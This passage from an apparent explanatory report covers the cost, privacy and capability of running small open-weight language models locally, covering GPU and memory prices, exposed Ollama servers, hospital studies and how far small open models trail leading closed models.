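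Software can recover part of the loss. Qwen 3.8 supports multi-token prediction, in which a mechanism that needs less computation guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together. The processor can check several tokens each time it reads the parameters, so when the guesses are right, the model writes faster than the formula's ceiling, which assumes one token per reading. When a guess is wrong, the model discards it and the guesses after it. On the Spark, the version using multi-token prediction was about 72% faster than the default version in LM Studio, the program Willison had been using, though it ran in a different program, which may account for some of the gain.

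Willison concluded that only speed stopped him from using the model every day. A year earlier, using a local model would also have meant giving up a lot of quality. Someone running the model on a $4,699 computer still waits longer for an answer than someone using a hosted model.

### How hardware prices rose

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. It sold for around $2,750 in the United States for much of 2025, briefly fell towards $2,000, and then climbed to $2,850, according to TweakTown's *It's official, high-end gamers*. By the summer of 2026 it regularly cost nearly $5,000, according to Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?*. One buyer ordered a card for $4,429 through Nvidia's own marketplace, but the manufacturer, Asus, refused to supply it at that price, and the same card went back on sale at $4,982, according to TNW's *GPU prices are approaching 2.5x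 their launch cost* (2026).

The price kept rising. On 15 November 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Athow (2026) reported in *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299* that the cheapest complete PC with the card cost $8,299 on Black Friday.

Smaller cards have since become more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest available cards in ten countries, found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. The entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month, although its price rose much less in most of the other countries. Nvidia also raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February 2026 without changing its specifications.

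Memory prices have risen mainly because of demand from AI datacentres. Their chips use high-bandwidth memory, which earns manufacturers more than the ordinary memory (DRAM) in laptops and phones. The three big manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have therefore shifted production towards it. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Consumer Reports that about 70% of the relevant capacity now goes to high-bandwidth memory. TrendForce, a market researcher, reported that DRAM contract prices rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second.

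Memory prices have since risen more slowly. In November, TrendForce expected a rise of 10% to 15% for the last quarter of 2026 and smaller quarterly rises through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, its forecasts for 2027 would add between 8% and 31% over the year to prices that are already very high.

Rising memory prices complicate the argument that small models spread power over AI. Developers can now fit a given level of capability into much less memory, but the companies building the largest datacentres are bidding up the price of memory for everyone else. The price of the RTX 5090 graphics card more than tripled between its launch and November 2026.

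### Buying a card compared with renting the model

People can use Qwen 3.8 27B without owning the hardware to run it. Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, and the marketplace OpenRouter passes requests on to them. In September 2026, OpenRouter's *qwen3.8 27b 20260814* listed hosts charging $0.04 to $0.99 per million input tokens and $1.05 to $3.20 per million output tokens. Users often pay much less because of discounts and because hosts charge less for text they have recently processed.

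Hosts can charge this little because they serve many people at once. A graphics card at home reads the whole model from memory to write one token for one person. A host can use the same read to write a token for each of dozens of customers, so they share the cost of the hardware. The host's hardware also stays busy when any one customer isn't using it.

The card pays for itself once the rent it saves, minus the electricity it uses, adds up to its price:

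years to break even = price of card / (yearly rent − yearly electricity)

Each new message in a conversation usually includes everything before it, so a user might send five tokens of input for every token of output. At that ratio, a million output tokens and the input that goes with them cost $5.45 at one of the more expensive hosts, which charges $0.45 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. They cost about $1.45 at a cheap host that charges $0.039 and $1.25.

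If an RTX 5090 draws its full 575 watts and writes 105 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.6 hours and 1.5 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 30 cents. This estimate favours buying because it assumes the card runs at its theoretical top speed and leaves out the rest of the computer and the electricity for processing the input.

| Output tokens | Yearly rent | Yearly electricity | Years to recover $6,599 |
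|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a day | $53 to $199 | $11 | 35 to 159 |
| 1 million a day | $527 to $1,989 | $111 | 3.5 to 16 |
| Non-stop (9.1 million a day) | $4,800 to $18,000 | $1,010 | 0.4 to 1.7 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about four of Willison's pelicans at the default setting, or 27 with reasoning off. That is already a lot for someone who mainly asks questions and drafts documents, and at that rate the card will be obsolete decades before it pays for itself. A programmer who runs an agent for much of the day might use a million tokens a day. That programmer could recover the card's cost in three and a half years compared with using an expensive host, but has no reason to choose one. Only someone who runs the card around the clock would clearly save money.

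At the launch price of $1,999, someone using a million tokens a day would have recovered the price of the card in 1.1 to 4.8 years. The price increase alone made a reasonable purchase for heavy users doubtful. Hosted prices for a given level of capability have also tended to fall, so breaking even takes longer.

Renting is often faster as well. One host on OpenRouter charged $1.49 per million output tokens and generated more than 800 tokens a second, nearly eight times the maximum speed of an RTX 5090 at home. The card's price of $6,599 would also pay for more than 27 years of a $20-a-month subscription to a closed model.

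People who bought a suitable card or laptop for another reason pay only for electricity. On these assumptions that is about 30 cents per million tokens, less than any of the hosts listed charged for output. An office that sends several requests to one card at once also generates more tokens each time the card reads the model, as a host does, and so recovers the price of the card sooner. Some people will pay extra to keep their data at home or to have a model that no provider can withdraw. But for a single person buying a card only to save money on AI, renting the same model is much cheaper.

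### Which computers are good enough

The RTX 5090 is the only current Nvidia gaming card with enough memory for the 17-gigabyte file. The next one down, the RTX 5080, has 16 gigabytes and cost $1,799 even on sale in late November (Kampman, 2026, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*). The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes and cost $839 (Kampman, 2026, *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday*). The RTX 5080 and 5070 can run the model only if the owner compresses it further or moves part of it to the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower. Some older cards, such as the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, have 24 gigabytes and can hold it.

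Graphics cards sell in large numbers, but most buyers choose cheaper ones. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 11.22 million boards of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, 9.9% fewer than in the previous quarter, although shipments normally grow in that season. Peddie notes that the market depends on people who buy mainstream systems and upgrade only when the improvement justifies the expense. He also expects that manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on their cards for a while, which would slow growth in the number of suitable machines.

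The alternative is a computer whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, like Willison's MacBook. With 32 gigabytes, such a machine has room for the quantized model, a moderately long text and the operating system. Few people buy that much memory without a particular reason, and Consumer Reports advises against paying for extra memory at current prices because it does little for ordinary use. The advice is sound for most shoppers, but the laptops they buy by following it can't run a 27-billion-parameter model.

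Even the Spark is cheap next to the half-million-dollar datacentre hardware that Willison used for comparison. A small company or a university department can afford one. It is harder to afford for a household or a student in a poorer country, since it costs far more than Apple's cheapest laptop, which Consumer Reports lists at $699.

Cheap laptops and phones can run smaller models. At about 5 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2.5 gigabytes of memory and one with 7 billion takes up 4.4. A device with 8 gigabytes also has to hold its operating system and other programs, so the 4-billion-parameter model fits comfortably but the 7-billion-parameter model barely fits. A device with 16 gigabytes has room for a mixture-of-experts model such as MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which would take up about 9 gigabytes.

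Some of these models are better than their size suggests. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, ranks slightly above Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in Artificial Analysis's comparison. Its speed on cheap hardware is a bigger problem. A phone or basic laptop might read 60 gigabytes of memory a second, which would limit a 7-billion-parameter model to about 14 tokens a second. A user could read a short answer as it appeared, but if the model first wrote as much reasoning as Qwen did about the pelican, the answer would take 27 minutes to begin.

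## What running a model locally does for privacy

Buying a graphics card rarely saves one person money, so people who run models at home often have other reasons. Lee and colleagues found that privacy is one of them. Encryption protects a prompt as it crosses the internet, but the computer that runs the model normally has to decrypt the prompt before processing it. Whoever controls that computer can then read the text, keep it or train on it, and a court can order them to hand it over.

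### Who receives a prompt

A prompt to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI's servers. When a user deletes a chat, the company erases it within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI lets consumers choose in their settings whether it trains on their chats, and doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days, as before.

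Users can't check how a company follows such rules. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

A court can also override the rules. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. The order applied even to temporary chats, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and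 Team versions of ChatGPT, and most companies that sent text to OpenAI's models from their own programs. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or companies with a zero-retention agreement.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company still holds some data from April to September of that year, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and says that only a small legal and security team can open it. The publishers also obtained a sample of chat logs from people who were not parties to the case. They had asked for 120 million logs and accepted 20 million, which OpenAI provided in December 2025, reportedly with so much blacked out that the court called the sample unusable (Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*).

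Renting an open-weight model changes which company receives the prompt. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* compares a closed and an open model on radiology reports, and includes the open one partly because privacy rules may require local hosting. But the researchers ran that model through Together AI, a hosting company, so the reports still went to someone else's servers. The host can read the prompt, and its terms determine how long it keeps the text and whether it uses the text for training. A court could also order the host to preserve logs. Using OpenRouter adds another company that handles the prompt.

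Renting an open model lets the customer choose a host in a particular country, or switch hosts if the terms get worse. The model's developer doesn't see the prompts unless it is also the host. Someone who wants to use a Chinese model without sending text to China can therefore rent it from a European company.

If the model runs on the user's machine, no outside company needs to receive the prompt. A court can still order the user to hand over saved chats, and a thief or someone else who uses the computer might read them. But the user decides what to save, and if a court orders an AI company to preserve chats for a lawsuit, the order can't cover chats the company never had.

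### How text can still get out

These benefits apply only if the whole task stays on the machine. When a local model searches the web, the search engine receives the query, which may contain the sensitive part of the question. An agent that uses an online calendar or a hosted coding tool sends text to those services too. Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, also offers models that run in its own cloud. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 79% of the publicly reachable Ollama servers in one scan listed at least one of these cloud models. Users can turn off the cloud functions with a setting.

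Software may also send telemetry, automatic reports to its maker about how people use it. Ganglani (2026) recorded the network traffic of an Ollama installation and, in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, lists telemetry from programs used with Ollama as one of three main risks. Telemetry doesn't necessarily include prompts. A user who wants to be certain that nothing is sent while the model runs can disconnect the computer from the internet, since a downloaded model doesn't need a connection.

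Ganglani's other two risks arise when people make a model reachable from other computers. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports finding 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were on the networks of consumer internet providers. Nearly half let the model call software tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than read its answers.

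A scan by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found only 7,675 open Ollama servers, according to Cornelißen. The lower count doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because SentinelLABS counted every machine that appeared at any point, and over a third of them appeared only once. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts the number at about 300,000. Censys, which scans the whole internet, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. But the largest group ran n8n, an automation platform, according to Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (2026).

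Rapid7's scan found signs that strangers had been on 54.8% of the open servers, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. On 55 servers, the model names contained the locations of password files and other sensitive data, although Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the attackers had obtained the files. When Lenhard put 14 decoy servers online, the first malicious request arrived within five hours (*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, 2026). Most requests were only checks of which models and versions were available, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to write something.

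A flaw in Ollama that Cyera disclosed in May 2026 could expose users' prompts and conversations to an attacker with access to the server. The attacker uploaded a model file that declared more data than it contained. Ollama read past the end of the file into other parts of its memory, which could hold them, and copied what it found into a new model. The attacker then used Ollama to send that model to another server. Ollama has since released an update that fixes the flaw, but users have to install it.

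Cyera states that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, while SentinelLABS and Ollama's own documentation say it does not. The difference may come from Docker, a tool many people use to install server software. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's example command for Docker makes the model reachable from outside, and that a common Linux firewall doesn't block those connections. Someone who installs the ordinary program on a laptop and leaves the settings alone avoids this problem. It is more likely to affect a small office that sets up one shared computer.

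Fine-tuning creates a different risk, because a model can sometimes repeat its training examples word for word when given a suitable opening. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2021 that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text, even when they had appeared in only one document. A model fine-tuned on private letters or patient records doesn't expose them this way while it stays on the owner's machine, but sharing the model may also share some of the text. The same would be true if someone stole the kind of personal model that Raffel proposes.

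Owners can reduce this risk by training on invented examples. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) tested this with radiology reports. The invented reports identified nobody, so a hospital could share them, but the model trained on them was less accurate.

### Keeping a large model

A business can keep using a large closed model and ask the provider not to store its text. Under its zero-retention agreement, OpenAI doesn't log prompts or answers, so it had none from these customers to preserve under the 2025 order. Its servers still process readable text, and the customer has to trust OpenAI not to store it. Such contracts are also hard for small organisations to arrange. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of local models, notes that they require legal review, an IT team and a budget for every query.

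Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with technical restrictions. In the usual design, the processor encrypts the memory of a running program so that the server's operator can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The user's device compares this fingerprint with that of the software inspectors have approved, and sends the prompt only if the two match.

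Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, has a similar aim but uses Apple's own server chips. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can open it, and that software is designed to delete the request after answering. Apple leaves out the tools administrators normally use to inspect a running server, and publishes the software for outside researchers to examine. If a court or a hacker forced Apple to install software that kept prompts, that software would have to appear in the public log before users' devices would send requests to it.

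Confidential computing can fail if someone breaks the hardware protections it relies on. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server, which a hosting company has and an outside hacker usually doesn't.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | What the user has to trust |
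|---|---|---|
| Consumer account with a closed service | The company and possibly its contractors | Policies that the company or a court can change |
| Zero-retention contract | The company, while it processes the text | The company's promise not to keep it |
| Open model rented from a host | The host | The host's policies and security |
| Confidential computing | Nobody else, if it works | The chips, the software and the people who inspect them |
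| Model on one's own machine | The owner and anyone who gets into the machine | The local software and the owner's ability to secure it |

### What hospitals got from local models

Hospitals often can't send patient records to an outside company, so they show how much ability an organisation gives up by running models locally. Lausanne University Hospital bars its staff from using outside AI services with patient data. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters there, on records written in French. Most of the results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses items or reports false ones.

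The models did very well at finding a planted fact in a long letter (best score 0.998) but badly at finding side effects of cancer treatment (best score 0.35). Doctors were generally dissatisfied with or neutral about the models' advice on patients' care. The best score for finding names, dates and other identifying details was 0.34, while an older and much smaller kind of language model, trained for that one task, scored 0.94. Removing such details is one way to make records safe enough to send elsewhere, so a specialised model may sometimes protect privacy better than a general one. The hospital used models from 2024 and early 2025 without fine-tuning, and newer models of the same size may do better.

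University Hospital Basel had better equipment, with eight datacentre GPUs, and tested models of up to 120 billion parameters on 300 German radiology reports. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 recorded where cancer had spread with 97.0% accuracy, against 98.4% for medical students and doctors. These scores make the gap look smaller than it is, because about 93% of the correct answers were "no", and a program that always answered "no" would have been about 93% accurate. On F1, the people scored 0.89 and the best model 0.83. Judging whether treatment had worked was harder. People were right 86.0% of the time, Qwen3 72.0% and the 120-billion-parameter model 78.3%.

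Neither hospital tested a closed model, but other studies have. In the fine-tuning comparison mentioned above, a small open model that fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts from radiology reports. In *Who labels best?*, open-weight models and versions of GPT-4 both reached F1 scores of up to 0.98 at labelling reports on blood clots in the lungs. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* found that the open models it tested did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat on another labelling task, so open models don't always match closed ones, even on narrow tasks.

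Open models did worse when writing for patients. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 8.3% of the simplified reports from Llama-3-70b and 10% of those from Mixtral-8x22B contained errors that could harm a patient, while none of GPT-4o's did. Neither open model is small, and all three models are now old.

A smaller model can answer questions about patients' records more accurately than a larger one. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,664 such questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 91.1% correctly, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 answered 50.4% correctly, barely better than simple text matching at 45.4%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as the best 70-billion-parameter models. A clinic would therefore have to test a model on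 its own records before relying on it, which takes staff time that a small clinic may not have.

### Who needs a small model for privacy

Small models matter most for people who can't let anyone else see their text and can't afford a server. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) gives dental schools and networks of small practices as examples. A therapist who wants to sort session notes, or a journalist searching documents from a confidential source, is in much the same position. They may already own a computer that can run a model of 4 billion parameters or more. Small models are also best at work like extracting facts from a document.

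Running a model locally also helps ordinary consumers, who have few other ways to protect their privacy. OpenAI's zero-retention agreement is for business customers, and the 2025 order covered every consumer version of ChatGPT. Owners of Apple devices have an alternative for requests that Apple's system can handle.

Large institutions need local hosting more than they need small models. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a service that University Hospital Bonn runs for more than 10,000 employees. The hospital designed the service to isolate the model because local hosting alone doesn't prevent leaks. An institution with similar staff and a GPU cluster like Basel's can run a much larger open model on its own premises, so choosing a small one mainly lets it buy fewer GPUs.

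A company mainly worried that a provider will store or train on its text can get most of the protection it wants from a zero-retention contract, while still using the best closed model. If it is worried about a particular developer or country, it can rent an open model from a host it trusts. Neither arrangement helps if the law or a promise to a client forbids any outside company from handling the text.

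The hardest case is a confidential question that a small model can't answer well. A lawyer might use a local model to find every mention of a payment in a client's files, but want the best available model to assess whether the payment was legal. If the lawyer pastes the relevant pages into a consumer chatbot, its provider receives the most sensitive part of the files, and only the rest stays private.

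## How far small open models trail the best models

How much that lawyer gives up by staying with the local model depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Researchers usually express this gap in months, as the age of the closed models that the open one has just matched.

### Computing a lag

The lag at a given score is the number of days between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first small open model to do so. Epoch AI's August 2025 figures include scores on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index current at the time. The first closed model to reach 52 was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. The first small open model to reach it was Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 and was released on 29 July 2025, a lag of 236 days.

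lag = 5 December 2024 to 29 July 2025 = 236 days ≈ 7.8 months

The result depends heavily on the score chosen. If the threshold is 53 instead of 52, o1 no longer meets it, and the lag is measured from o3-mini, which scored 55 and came out on 30 January 2025. The lag is then 180 days, or 5.9 months. Because a single index point can change the result by almost two months, comparing one pair of models gives only a rough estimate, and careful estimates average over many scores or dates.

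A small model with a lag of eight months matches the best closed models of eight months ago, but small models may take more or less time than that to match today's best. The lag is also measured from public release dates. Developers sometimes use a model internally for months before they sell it, so open models can trail the leading labs' newest models by more than the measured lag.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

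Epoch's study, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, covers models that fit on the best gaming card of their time. The researchers counted models of up to 28 billion parameters when that card was the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. They assumed 4-bit quantization and a text of about 8,000 tokens. They fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to those of the best models overall, then measured the average distance between the lines.

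| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI put the overall lag at 6 to 12 months. The three shorter lags are not fully independent, because one comes from an index that includes the tests behind the other two. The longest lag comes from LM Arena, the only measure without fixed questions, where people ask whatever they like and vote on the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But votes also reward an appealing style, and LM Arena was the measure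 on which small models were catching up. Their best ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models overall.

The study makes small models look worse by leaving out models too big for the card's memory, which an owner can still run slowly. It also assumes shorter answers than the 20,000 tokens a reasoning model can write, which makes small models look better. At that length, Epoch's estimate of the working memory rises from 6.6 to 15 gibibytes, which would leave room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. This matters less than it did because newer designs like Qwen 3.8 need much less working memory.

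### One model with scores of 52 and 20

Small models improved quickly in the year after that study. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier and could score higher with more reasoning. The small model was much worse on factual knowledge. At the time, the best open model of any size scored 51 and the best closed models scored 57, 15 points above the small model.

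In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point below open models many times its size. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60 and the best open model, Kimi K3, at 57. The index changed slightly between the two dates, but most scores moved by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The small model was therefore about eight points behind the best model, roughly half the gap in April.

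Artificial Analysis then replaced most of the tests in its index, and the same Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20 on the November version. Its comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, and that model is itself about three months behind the best closed models.

The model's score fell from 52 to 20 because the scoring changed, while its weights stayed the same. VentureBeat reported that an earlier revision, in January 2026, had cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, also without any change to the models. Scores can be safely compared only within one version. By that standard, the small model did lose ground to the best open model, trailing it by five points in August and 26 in November.

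This is partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after August. But the small model also fell further behind models it had nearly matched. GLM-5.2 had been one point ahead of it, and its successor, GLM-5.3, is 12 points ahead. Size alone doesn't explain the new ranking, since Qwen 3.8 27B still beats two open models with 375 billion and 501 billion parameters, which both score 18.

### Why harder tests reopened the gap

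The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that only one of the nine tests in the current index, the factual knowledge test AA-Omniscience, stayed nearly the same between August and November. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond and older tests of scientific programming and long documents. It replaced the tests of physics, expert-level questions and command-line work with harder versions. It also added tests of repairing real software projects, scientific computing, and office work drawn from simulated business projects that last several weeks.

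Easy tests hide differences between good models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a simple way to see this. It treats a model's chance of getting a question right as depending on the model's ability, a, minus the question's difficulty, d:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

Suppose a large model has an ability of 2 and a small one an ability of 1. On questions with a difficulty of −1, they score 95% and 88%, a gap of seven points. On questions with a difficulty of 2, the same models score 50% and 27%, a gap of 23 points. On much harder questions, both models fail nearly every time and the gap in points shrinks again, although the large model gets more than twice as many right as the small one.

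Strict marking further widens the gaps between models' scores. Several of the new tests give no credit for a nearly complete job. In FrontierCode, for example, a software change scores zero if it fails any essential check. If a job has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 95% of the time completes the whole job about 60% of the time, while a model that meets each one 85% of the time completes it about 20% of the time.

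The tests are also new, so developers have had less chance to train for them. If Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.8 to the kinds of question in the older index, that alone would have lowered its score on the new one. All three effects probably contributed, but the published totals are not detailed enough to separate this one from the other two. The November index is the better guide for people who want a model to carry out whole jobs, while people who mainly ask short questions may notice a gap closer to the one in August.

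### The best small models in December 2026

Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to estimate a model's general ability from all the firm's tests. Because the method accounts for each test's difficulty, it suits comparisons over time better than a plain average. In early December, Artificial Analysis had three small models almost level at the top: Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, both with 300, and Nanbeige4.3-33B with 299.

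Differences of a few points on this scale mean little. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 and Qwen 3.8 27B at 303. The Nanbeige model's score then fell by seven points in about two weeks, presumably because Artificial Analysis recalculates every score as new results come in.

The best small models had improved little since August. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Qwen 3.8 27B. The newest small models need less compute to run, because they use only 3 to 5.4 billion parameters for each token, but they are hardly more capable by these measures. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November. The lag grows by one month for each month that the best small score does not rise.

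Raschka's calculations imply a minimum for that lag. Ergo, which Amazon released at the start of December, is the best American open model, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier. Inkling 2 Small, a much larger relative of Inkling 2 Mini, scored 31, the highest of any American open model on the November index. If Ergo scores at least 31, closed models must have passed the small models' score of 20 before they passed Ergo's. The best small models would then be at least 177 days, or almost six months, behind, and because their score is so much lower, the lag could well be closer to 12 months. Epoch's range from 2025 therefore still looks about right, though its lower end now looks optimistic.

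### Open models of any size

The shorter lags that often appear in the news are for the largest open models, which an individual can't run at home.

| What the estimate compares | Estimate by | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
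| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch's four-month estimate comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly ahead of it. The definition of catching up was generous, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each based on a random resampling of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

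Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error were several points wide and overlapped heavily. Whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro depends on how much uncertainty the definition of catching up allows.

Epoch AI says even this estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

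Whether the lag is still shrinking depends on the measure, but it clearly shrank in the early days. SemiAnalysis compares models on tests from their own period, because old models would all score close to zero on new tests. On that measure, Meta's largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

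Since then the trend has been less clear. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the four months it found for early 2026. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* started from a popular chart that showed the gap on the Intelligence Index closing, which is presumably the source of the date in the title. But the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was still 93 days behind.

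### Training for the test

In 2026, open models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and by eight to ten months on private ones. These estimates come from about 110 cases, across 17 benchmarks, in which an open model passed a score that a closed model had passed earlier. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

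Public test questions can inflate a model's score in two ways. The first is contamination, where the questions or their answers end up in the training text, often by accident, because people post them on the web. The second is tuning to the test, where a developer trains on large numbers of similar questions or keeps whichever version of a model scores best. Tuning leaves no copied questions to find, and it can make a small model look much stronger than it is, as the 2023 experiment with imitations of ChatGPT showed on one factual test.

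The private figures may overstate how far open models lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to store anything, and a host's faulty set-up can make a model's answers worse. Such faults may explain some of the difference of about four months, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

To measure contamination directly, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems in 2024, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of the public benchmark GSM8K. A model that had learned to solve such problems should have done equally well on both sets, but some scored up to 8% lower on the new one. Microsoft's Phi models, which had seemed strong for their size, were among those that did consistently worse, while the leading closed models showed little difference. Even the affected models could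 still solve most kinds of new problem, so memorised questions had inflated their scores but did not account for most of their ability.

In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 even when the rewards were random or wrong, which should teach a model nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and had it generate the rest. It reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's figure was zero. When the researchers trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its scores.

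This affects some of the evidence for distillation, because DeepSeek's smallest student model started from a Qwen2.5 model and part of its high score on MATH-500 may come from memory. The training samples also taught it a way of working that the base model lacked, so memory doesn't explain all of its results. Still, a high score on an old public benchmark is weak evidence that a small model can handle unfamiliar problems. Artificial Analysis removed MATH-500 from its index in August 2025.

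### From months to the length of tasks

One way to convert a lag in months into a difference in capability is to use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

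Growth has since been faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

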